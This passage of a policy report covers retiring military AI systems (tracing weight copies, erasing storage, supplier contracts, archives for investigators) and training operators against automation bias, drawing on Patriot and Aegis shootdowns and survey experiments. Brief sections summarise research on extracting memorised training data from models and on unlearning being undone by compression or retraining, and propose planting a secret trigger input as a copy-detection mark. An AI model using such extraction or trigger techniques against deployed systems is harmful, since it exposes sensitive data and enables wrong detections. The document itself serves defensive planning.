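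The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires a unit to stop using a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. This withdrawal may be temporary. Under the same directive, individual commands can approve projects with minor or moderate ethical risks, while those with critical risks go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. It would make sense for the official who approved a system, or a successor at the same level, to decide on its retirement.

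In the United States, authorising officials answer only for security, so someone else has to retire a system that is secure but no longer useful. The programme office may lose part of its budget if the system is retired, and the unit using it may depend on it, so neither is a neutral judge. An expiry date helps because someone then has to argue for keeping the system rather than for removing it.

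Before the old system is retired, the commander needs a replacement, more analysts or a smaller task. As with an update, a replacement should run alongside the old system at first, and the unit should keep the old one, disconnected, for a fixed period after the switch. A forced retirement leaves less time for this, as with the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude.

### From the inventory to the signature

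The Pentagon's guide is most useful as a list of what to look for. According to DoD, disposal has to account for the infrastructure that hosted the model and for the model's data, weights, test results, containers and web applications. DoD is concerned that AI systems gather so much data in one place that careless disposal could give an adversary a great deal of it at once. A container may hold a complete copy of the weights, and an enemy can learn from test results what the model fails to recognise. But the guide's decommissioning section does not mention backups, suppliers' copies or models derived from the retired one, and it refers readers to other documents for the procedure.

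A team would normally begin by listing every copy of the model and everything that depends on it. Copies turn up in rollback folders, on test rigs and on engineers' laptops. Searching for files identical to the released one will miss compressed versions, such as those on drones, so the team also needs to check the release records. Dependencies are harder to find. For example, if a planning tool treats an empty list of detections as a clear area, switching off the detector will make the map look safer. Turning the system off for a day during an exercise should expose most such problems.

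Administrators then close user accounts and revoke the keys and certificates that identify each device to the network. They often forget service accounts, which programs use to log in to one another, because nobody notices they still work. They must keep the keys that decrypt stored data until the team has copied whatever it needs for the archive, since the data can't be read without them.

Next, the team moves the records it must keep into the archive. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the draft of a US government standard, strongly advises system owners to consult privacy, freedom-of-information and records officers before they erase anything. The National Security Agency (NSA) adds a check with the National Cryptologic Museum for its own equipment, in case a device has historical value.

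The team waits until then to sanitise the storage and dispose of the hardware. Sanitising means making the data unrecoverable to a stated level of effort. Under the NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), staff remove labels and markings before they destroy a device. An official then decides whether to treat the remains as unclassified, and no one may release them for recycling before that decision.

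At the end, someone who did not do the work checks the evidence for each item on the original list and signs a certificate. A useful certificate gives each item's serial number, the method, the date and the person responsible. It also lists any items the team could not find, because a certificate with no missing items is probably incomplete if the system spent years in the field.

### Overwriting, physical destruction and cryptographic erasure

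NIST's draft sorts sanitisation methods by how hard the data would be to recover. Clearing protects against someone who connects the drive to a computer and uses ordinary software. Purging and destroying both protect against a state-of-the-art laboratory, but purging may leave the drive usable, while destroying does not. The final version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) replaced the 2014 edition in September 2025. According to NIST's summary of the changes, the standard now focuses more on how to run a sanitisation programme and when to trust a vendor's erase function than on hands-on choices for each device.

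Overwriting, the usual way to clear a drive, replaces the old data with new. It works poorly on flash memory, the kind in drones and most laptops, because the drive spreads data across spare cells that the user's software cannot reach. In NIST's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, but the user can address only 900. The other 124 gigabytes could hold 62 copies of a two-gigabyte model. Overwriting the drive repeatedly does not solve this. Some older procedures used as many as 39 passes, but NIST advises against multiple passes because they add very little protection.

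Overwriting is not enough to declassify a storage drive. The US defence checklist reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025) allows a cleared drive to be reused only in its original classified environment. To declassify it, the owner has to sanitise it by an approved method or physically destroy it.

NSA's manual, which the Pentagon's guide requires teams to follow when they dispose of AI systems, gives different instructions for each kind of storage:

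| Storage | Main approved methods | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic hard drive | Demagnetise it and bend the platters, disintegrate it, or burn it above 670°C | The demagnetiser has lost strength |
| Heat-assisted hard drive, sold since about 2020 | Burn it above 670°C | Staff mistake it for an ordinary hard drive |
| Hybrid drive | Disintegrate it, burn it above 670°C, or treat the disk and circuit board separately | Demagnetising leaves the flash chips intact |
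| Flash memory | Disintegrate it or burn it above 500°C | Staff mistake it for a magnetic drive |
| Ordinary working memory | Cut all power for at least an hour | A backup battery keeps the data alive |

NIST warns that a laboratory may still read parts of a drive that has a bullet hole through it. As drives become denser, each fragment holds more data, so NIST advises against shredding or pulverising any storage except the least sensitive. NSA instead publishes lists of destruction machines it has evaluated and updates them every quarter.

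Cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key instead of the data, typically takes a fraction of a second and leaves the drive usable. It fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, and it may leave unencrypted remnants if someone stored the weights on the drive before turning on encryption. The encrypted data also stays on the drive, so anyone who later finds a weakness in the encryption could recover it. That risk matters less for a model that will be useless to an enemy in three years than for fingerprints.

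Cloud customers share the provider's drives with others, so cryptographic erasure may be the only method available to them. The Pentagon's guide therefore treats destroying the keys as the way to destroy cloud data. But it also requires disposal to follow NSA's manual, which doesn't list cryptographic erasure. A programme could probably satisfy both requirements by destroying the keys immediately and requiring the provider to burn or disintegrate the drives when it retires them. The guide does not specify whether DoD intends this.

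### The biometric devices on eBay

The best-documented failure of military data disposal involves handheld scanners that American forces used to identify people in Afghanistan and Iraq. In 2022, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association, bought six of them from an online auction house. The club's own account, *CCC captures U.S. military biometrics database* (linus, 2022), reports that none of the devices had encrypted storage and that a well-documented standard password was enough to access them.

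One device held the names, fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of 2,632 people. It was last used between Kabul and Kandahar in mid-2012, so the data had gone unerased for about ten years. IAPP's *Biometric database sold on eBay for $68*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times, gives the same number of people and a price of $68. The database included known terrorists and wanted people, but also contractors who had worked for the US government and people whom soldiers had merely stopped at checkpoints. Some of the people in it could be killed if the data reached the Taliban.

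The Pentagon's press secretary said the department could not confirm that the data was authentic and asked for the device back, according to Gizmodo. The club had also reported the problem to the Pentagon, which referred it to the manufacturer. Two and a half months later, the researchers were able to order another device.

When the lead researcher, Matthias Marx, scanned himself and switched one device off, it prompted him to upload the results to a US Special Operations Command server, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Techdirt's *Grab A US Military Device Full Of Biometric Data For Only $68*. The prompt is a good reason to cancel a device's network identity separately, although it does not prove that the server would have accepted the connection. Administrators can cancel the identity even when they no longer know where the device is.

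The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Control and Accountability of DoD Biometric Data Collection Technologies* (2023) helps explain how a device could leave military control with its data intact. Commands kept adequate inventories of their scanners, but no policy required them to certify that they had wiped a scanner before handing it to the Defense Logistics Agency, which disposes of surplus equipment. Agency officials told the inspectors that they had neither the authority nor the expertise to check. Commands also used different forms to record the wiping. The inspectors did not trace the devices that the club had bought, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

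The inspectors recommended setting encryption standards and making wiping and record-keeping compulsory. The responsible office agreed and expected to publish a revised directive by the end of 2024. Mediapresser's *How Biometric Technologies Are Being Used Today* reports that Congress then ordered the same changes within 180 days in the defence act for 2025. It is unclear whether these changes have been made. A copy of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 8521.01E* (2016) on a Pentagon website has no amendments later than October 2018. A new US Army biometrics regulation took effect in July 2026. *Biometric Program and DoD Biometric Data Management* (Zavada, 2026) reports that it covers how the Army stores, retains and secures the data. Readers need an official access card to open the regulation itself.

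These scanners would have been simple to erase, since each kept its data in an ordinary database on a single device. A trained model is harder to erase because parts of its training data can survive in the weights, and because copies of the weights spread to other devices.

### What the weights reveal and where they go

Erasing the training images does not necessarily remove them from the model. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Vardi and colleagues recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small classifiers trained on a few hundred pictures. A military detector trained on many thousands of images would be a much harder target. Language models have leaked training text even to people who could only query them. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about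 $200 on queries to ChatGPT and obtained more than 10,000 passages it had memorised.

An enemy can also learn something useful without recovering any training images. If a detector recognises one variant of a launcher much better than another, its owner probably had good pictures of the first. Teams should therefore protect the weights at least as strictly as the most sensitive data used to train them.

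Deleting a retired model does not delete the models derived from it. A supplier may have fine-tuned the model for another customer, meaning that it continued the training with new data, or used the model's answers to train a smaller one. These derived models can inherit the original's blind spots. Auditors cannot find them by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, because changing one weight changes a file's fingerprint. The owner needs a record, kept from the start, of which models were derived from which.

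Nobody can prove that every copy of a file has been destroyed. Copying leaves no mark on the original, and a certificate of destruction covers only known copies. Suppose 30 people could download the weights during the model's service, and each independently had a 1% chance of keeping a copy. There would be a 26% chance that at least one copy survives. With five people, the chance would be about 5%. Precautions during service, such as limiting and logging downloads, may therefore matter more than how thoroughly the team destroys the drives at the end.

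### Contracts, audits and machine unlearning

A contract can cover copies of a system that the government has no way to delete itself. It should require the supplier to list every place where it keeps the weights and data, every model it has derived from them, and every subcontractor that received a copy. It should also set a deadline for deletion, including backups, and bind any company that buys the supplier. The last clause is useful because suppliers can be sold, as when Apple bought the firm that maintained Google's Maven algorithms.

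The supplier will resist some of this, because general improvements that it made while working on the military model may be in all its products, and it cannot easily separate them. A workable compromise is to ban derived models only where the training used sensitive military data, and to require the supplier to list the other derived models.

Practice seems to lag behind. Under Britain's JSP 936, projects are to consider through-life support and access when they write contracts. But CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the directive's duties on monitoring and continuing assurance have not yet become specific contract terms. In the United States, a provision known as Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to develop security requirements for contractors that handle model weights or training data for it, according to OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade*. The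 Pentagon could use those requirements to demand evidence of deletion.

The strongest clause gives the government control of the encryption keys for everything the supplier stores. The government then doesn't need the supplier's help to make the stored copies of the model unreadable. It cannot be sure that no other copies exist, because the supplier has to decrypt the weights to train or run the model and could have saved a copy then.

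Auditors can check a supplier's list against its download logs, backup catalogues and storage bills. If the supplier was billed for 40 terabytes in the month after it reported deleting everything, auditors should ask why. Engineers can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret input, which auditors can then try on another company's model if they suspect it is a copy. A match is strong evidence of copying, but a missing match doesn't rule it out, since further training may have removed the unusual answer. This method is doubtful for weapons because anyone who learned the secret input could use it to cause a wrong detection.

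Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. It would be useful when a descendant model has to stay in service after an ally withdraws permission to use its images. The most dependable form is partial retraining. Developers divide the data into, say, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. If all the ally's images are in one part, they need to retrain only one model. But if 40 withdrawn images are scattered at random, they will affect about 17 of the 20 parts on average, so this method avoids little retraining. Each model also learns from less data, which can lower accuracy.

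Faster methods adjust the existing weights until the model appears to have forgotten the information. Tests on language models suggest that much of it often remains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, examined methods designed to preserve a model's general skills. The treated models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after the researchers compressed them by storing each weight in four bits. Armed forces often compress models to fit the processors in drones, which could restore information they meant to erase.

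Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained treated models on some of the facts they were meant to have forgotten. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other forgotten facts, which the models could not have worked out from the first ones. Newer methods may do better, and neither experiment involved a target detector. But an owner should not accept an unlearning method as a substitute for deletion until someone has tested it against both compression and retraining on the same kind of model.

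Unlearning is also hard to prove. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with and without a particular example can lead to the same weights. An auditor therefore cannot establish from the weights alone that a supplier has removed an ally's images, and has to check how the supplier trained the model.

### What to keep for investigators

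A strike in a model's last month of service may lead to an inquiry years later. Logs show what the model did, but to find out why it labelled a bus as a missile launcher, for example, investigators have to run the same version, with the exact weights, on the stored image. They confirm that it makes the same mistake, then change the background or the angle to see when the mistake disappears. If the team has destroyed everything by then, investigators can't run these tests.

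The Pentagon's guide includes test results among the things that disposal must account for, which a hurried team could read as an instruction to destroy them. A commander whose unit made a fatal mistake may also have personal reasons to prefer a thorough erasure. But as NIST's draft notes, US law forbids agencies to destroy federal records except through set procedures.

A sealed archive resolves most of the conflict. For each version that a unit used in operations, it should hold:

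- the weights, confidence thresholds and settings
- the host software and at least one working example of the processor
- the logs and stored inputs from strikes, accidents and near misses
- the test results, and the decisions to field, update and retire the system
- a record of which vehicle ran which version on which dates

The list should include the processor because a compressed model may produce slightly different outputs on other hardware. Investigators can confirm that nobody has altered an archived weights file by checking it against a digital fingerprint recorded on the day of release and stored separately.

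An office outside the unit and the programme should hold the archive, offline and encrypted. The key can be split into three shares, each held by a different office, so that any two can rebuild it. A thief would need to steal two shares, because one alone reveals nothing about the key. If each office has a 5% chance of losing its share over ten years, and the losses are independent, the chance of losing access to the archive is about 0.7%, compared with 5% if one office holds the whole key.

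Personal data needs a stricter rule, since the longer it stays in the archive, the more chance it has to leak. The owner can keep images connected with a strike or a complaint and erase footage of passers-by. Each item should have a destruction date, which should be suspended while an inquiry is open. When the last date passes, the office destroys the archive's storage and all copies of the key shares.

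### 200 drones, two servers and a supplier's cloud

Suppose a force retires a target-recognition model that has classified weights and is installed on 200 drones. Each drone stores the current version and the previous one, which makes 400 copies of the weights. Two servers each hold all eight released versions, and each server has a full backup, which adds 32 copies. The supplier keeps the training data, the eight releases and an unknown number of intermediate versions in its cloud.

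The force takes three weeks to complete the inventory and finds 194 drones in working order and four wrecks in a depot. Two drones went missing over enemy territory. The force wants to run a new model on 150 of the working drones and scrap the other 44.

| Item | What the team does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 150 drones to reuse | Destroys the storage keys, installs new software and new keys | A failed attempt to load the old model on each drone |
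| 44 drones to scrap and four wrecks | Removes and burns the flash storage | 48 serial numbers checked before burning |
| Two missing drones | Cancels their network identities and assumes the enemy has the weights | None for the weights |
| Two servers and their backups | Copies records to the archive, closes accounts, destroys the drives | Serial numbers and the backup catalogue |
| Supplier's cloud | Destroys the keys that the government holds, tells the supplier to delete the rest | The key service's log and the supplier's signed statement |

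The 150 drones stay in the same classified environment, so the team doesn't have to burn their storage, but it does have to confirm that the drones encrypted the weights from the beginning. If an early batch left the factory with encryption turned off, the team has to burn those drones' storage along with the 48 storage units.

The inspector should check all 150 drones, because a single unerased one is enough to expose the model. Checking a sample is a good way to estimate the failure rate, but it can easily miss a single drone. If the team failed to erase eight drones, a random sample of 46 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but if it failed to erase only one, the chance falls to 31%.

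The force learns from the supplier's statement that, two years earlier, the supplier fine-tuned the fifth release for an allied navy, which still uses the result. The contract did not forbid this. The force cannot delete the navy's model, but it can warn the navy that two drones with related weights are probably in enemy hands, and that decoys designed against one model may also fool the other.

The certificate can then account for 428 of the 432 copies in the force's own inventory and record the other four as lost on the missing drones. It should list the archive separately, with its destruction date, and state that the navy's model, which was derived from this system, still exists. For the cloud, the official can sign only for the keys that the government destroyed, and attach the supplier's assurance for everything else.

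## Training the people who test, operate and retire the systems

The official who signs the certificate for those 200 drones has to know that a compressed copy of a model is still a copy, and that a supplier's statement does not prove deletion. The earlier stages also depend on people, because a commander who receives a monitoring alert has to know what to restrict, and an operator has to be willing to use the off switch.

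### What each group must be able to do

| Group | Main skill | An exercise that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Judging outputs, taking over, switching functions off | Finding planted errors among genuine detections |
| Commanders | Deciding where the unit may rely on the system | Restricting a detector when snow is forecast |
| Testers | Designing trials and knowing how far a result reaches | Noticing that 3,000 frames from ten passes are only ten trials |
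| Maintainers | Installing versions, rolling them back, keeping sensors and logs working | Restoring old weights together with their old threshold |
| Lawyers | Comparing the test evidence with the intended use | Objecting when a desert test supports use in a city |
| Buyers | Securing access to weights, notice of changes and deletion | Finding the clause missing from a draft contract |
| Disposal staff | Tracing copies and choosing the right method of erasure | Telling a hybrid drive from a magnetic one |

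These groups also need to share what they know, so that crews learn a system's limits and specialists learn how crews use it. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) recounts an earlier accident with Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, which tracked incoming missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. Technical specialists knew this and had written a software patch, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on that long.

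Testers need enough experience of operations to judge unfamiliar behaviour. DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, built a program for aerial dogfights that beat a human pilot in simulation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Josh Wallin of CNAS told an audience that when the agency put the program in a real aircraft, the safety pilots often switched it off because of the same novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers. Some of those manoeuvres may have been dangerous and others merely strange. A safety pilot should stop the run in either case and record why, so that the team can later work out whether the manoeuvre was dangerous.

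### Compliance during a shift

Suppose it has just begun to snow, and a detector labels a lorry outside a village as a missile launcher with 90% confidence. The operator needs to know the system's tested limits, preferably from a single page that lists the terrain, weather and ranges in the tests, the objects the model tends to confuse, and the date of the last update. If few of the test images showed snow, the system is outside those limits, and the operator can't use the confidence score to judge whether the label is right.

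The operator should then withhold approval and ask for data from another sensor. This is hard when a commander is waiting, so operators need to practise refusing under time pressure, and commanders need to practise accepting a refusal from someone who cannot prove that the machine is wrong. If the second sensor shows a farm lorry, the operator should report the false label even though nobody was harmed, so that the next unit to use the detector in snow is warned.

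Under the law of armed conflict, attackers may aim only at military targets, must do what is feasible to verify them, and must call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They must also refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A model can label a launcher correctly without showing how many people are asleep in the house beside it, so trainees should practise cases in which the model is right but the attack would still be unlawful.

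### How Patriot crews came to trust the machine

The Patriot missile system provides the best-documented case of crews following their training and still killing people on their own side. Its software used hand-written rules rather than a trained model, but its crews, like users of newer systems, had to decide very quickly whether to believe a machine's label.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces how the Army came to rely on the Patriot system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot recommends a shot and an operator has to approve it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft could be in the way. Patriot covers a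 much lower and busier part of the sky, so when the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step. The Army left the war confident in the system, then cut training and assigned less experienced crews to it. In 1992 Hawley drafted a paper that warned of the dangers, but it had no effect. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 official Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

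### The Tornado and the Hornet

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery's crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

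The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Its computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have, and the descending Tornado met them.

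The inquiry also faulted the training. The Army taught crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It also taught them to recognise generic threats rather than the threats specific to Iraq or false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

After this accident, commanders wanted another check before any shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. It could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April this precaution contributed to the death of Lt. Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. By Hawley's account, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at the battalion's command post ordered the launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or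 didn't remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at the false track, and the interceptor homed in on the Hornet.

US Central Command gave a different account. Its summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes two batteries and a command centre that each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain the original mistake. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gives no details. The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, the crews treated the system's output as confirmed when nobody had checked it independently. Agreement between batteries is weak confirmation if similar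 software and interference can cause the same error in all of them.

### What the inquiries concluded

The American investigators of the Tornado loss found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules and the training among the causes. These findings are compatible because a crew can follow a bad rule correctly, so compliance alone can be a misleading measure of training.

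The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success, since Patriot had engaged all nine missiles that threatened its defended areas. The board blamed the shootdowns on poor IFF performance, weak links between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

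Rare targets were again the problem. Patriot mistakenly shot at a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,000 sorties, but Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know the error rate per engagement, which training on missile attacks alone does not provide.

The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that a correct reply to the encrypted IFF challenge would have prevented the engagement, and better training might have prevented it too. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* therefore gives automation too much of the blame when it concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss, although it accepts that other systems might have prevented it.

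The Army later taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. It also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and increased oversight of engagement decisions. But Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not substantially longer, that soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes recurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

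### The contrast with Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles and has automatic functions much like Patriot's. Kahn and colleagues argue in a 2024 study that the Army biased its crews towards trusting the machine, while the Navy biased its sailors towards human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, even when Aegis could do it alone. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and describes training as never finished.

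The manual calls for less scepticism when time is short. If no correct IFF reply arrives, sailors "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this rule might have fired on the Tornado too.

Human judgement also failed in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that sceptical training can lead people to reject a correct output. However, the 1991 manual cannot establish what the crew had learned three years earlier, and extreme stress alone may explain the error.

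A more recent accident raises doubts about the Navy's approach. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a 152-page investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the shootdown happened a week after the ship's strike group entered the Red Sea and hours after the group's first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen.

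Investigators concluded that the commanding officer's decision to fire was neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" given the information available, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). Janes adds that the cruiser had too few chances to train with the rest of the group, and that its crew lacked "forceful backup", the habit of speaking up when a superior seems to be making a mistake. Without that habit, involving more people in a decision does not protect against error.

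The two services' records support the claim that doctrine and training influence which errors crews make. They don't establish which service's approach is safer, because there were few accidents and the systems operated in different airspace.

### An experiment with 9,000 adults

Accident reports cannot separate the effect of trust in a machine from other causes. To isolate that effect, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including Britain, China, Russia and the United States. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its wings and tail.

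After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer, while the rest had no advice, for comparison. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

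Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% partway up and fell to 16% at the top. Other influences were also modest. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by about 1.7.

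Teaching people about AI may first increase and then reduce their reliance on it, but the curve does not establish this. Respondents were not randomly assigned different levels of knowledge, and three-quarters of them scored below about a third on an index that runs from zero to one, so the drop in reliance at high scores is based on relatively few people. If the curve does reflect the effect of learning, a short introductory course could make complete beginners more likely to trust AI too much.

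Changing an answer after advice is also a poor measure of overreliance. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Trained analysts may behave differently because they have real skill of their own to weigh against the machine's.

### The same test with West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), calls the result the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

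| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it had not, while the public made almost no distinction. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it makes honest test reports more important, because an exaggerated claim of testing would mislead these cadets more than it would civilians.

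Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets also answered three years after the civilians, and ChatGPT had appeared in between. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and received a little course credit. They were much better at the task. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, but the comparison cannot adjust for how hard people tried. Civilians who scored 52% on untimed practice questions with feedback may not have been trying very hard.

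Participants' background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for whether they were cadets or civilians. This weakens the case that the cadets did better because of lessons about AI. General military training, selection or motivation are at least as plausible explanations.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44% to 45%. That figure appears to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The analysis covers 516 cadet rounds, and 236 cadets would have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, so the researchers seem to have counted nearly all of them. The rate is therefore a poor measure of distrust. The experiment also did not test whether people miss a target because an AI raised no alarm. The cadets were in no danger, and experienced sergeants or officers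 might do better or worse.

### Training against design and time pressure

ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, argues that the main risks come from design rather than operators, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The Tornado case partly supports this, because even perfect training would not have supplied the battery's missing data link or given the crew more than a minute to decide. But a crew that had practised with false alarms might have used that minute differently.

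Workload limits how carefully operators can check targets, however well they are trained. Maven Smart System can process 5,000 targets a day. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking them all takes 167 hours, which would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Five people working the same shifts would have less than half a minute for each check. Commanders can allow more time per check after fielding by adding staff or slowing the system down, so ARI's claim is more convincing for screens and sensors than for the pace of work.

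Hawley also considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay alert for hours when nothing unusual happens. An Army general described the Patriot crews' job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A reliable system makes this worse. One research review that Kahn and colleagues cite in the cadet study found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Another review they cite found that the most effective designs make users check an output for themselves, and that poor explanations can increase misplaced trust. A screen could, for example, prompt the operator to label an object before showing the model's label.

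None of these studies varied training, interface and time pressure in the same experiment, so their results don't show which matters most. Training probably helps most when operators have the time and information to disagree with the system. If they lack either, the force should fix that first. It may be tempted to run a course instead, because a course is cheaper than a redesign.

### Existing courses and evidence that they work

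The US Air Force Test Pilot School has run a course with Stanford University called "Test of AI and Emerging Technologies", in which students develop and test AI robots. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reports that Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, suggested giving units their own qualified AI testers, identified by a special patch, because a central test organisation may be too slow in wartime. A unit tester could run a regression test on an overnight update, but would have little independence from a commander who wants to use the update.

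Courses on general-purpose AI tools emphasize how to use them. In December 2025, the month the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for such tools, Marines at Camp Lejeune attended an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Command Course on writing prompts and building efficient workflows, according to *Military Implications in the Age of AI*, an opinion article. The article argues that most AI training for service members covers what the tools can do, and calls for more on their limits and errors. Training also has to deal with staff who trust the tools too much or refuse to use them. Randall Sharo of US Fleet Cyber Command told a conference that some staff will "cede responsibility to the model" and others will resist it entirely, according to MeriTalk.

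West Point teaches AI to all its cadets, and the 2025 experiment provides at least indirect evidence that this helps. The published descriptions of the Test Pilot School and Marine courses cover what students do but do not include whether graduates make fewer mistakes.

The Pentagon has also struggled to establish whom it needs to train. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit for Congress, found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills. The auditors recommended that it assign responsibility for this work, set a timeline and make its staffing plans consistent. The department planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 and to complete the other steps for identifying the workforce by March 2027. In September 2025 GAO still listed all three recommendations as open, and the department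 had partly addressed only the one on staffing plans. Even complete records would omit many people who need training, because a commander or disposal clerk who handles an AI-enabled system may not hold an AI job.

To find out whether a course works, an armed force could assign operators to it at random and later give everyone the same exercise with planted errors. Suppose untrained operators accept 20% of the errors and the course is meant to halve that. With one planted error per person, the trial needs about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With ten errors each, it would need only about 20 in each group if every answer were independent, but operators who accept one error tend to accept others, so the real number lies in between. Testers also have to count the genuine targets that operators reject, or a course that teaches people to distrust everything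 will look like a success. Repeating the exercise after six months would show whether the effect lasts.

### Retraining people after an update

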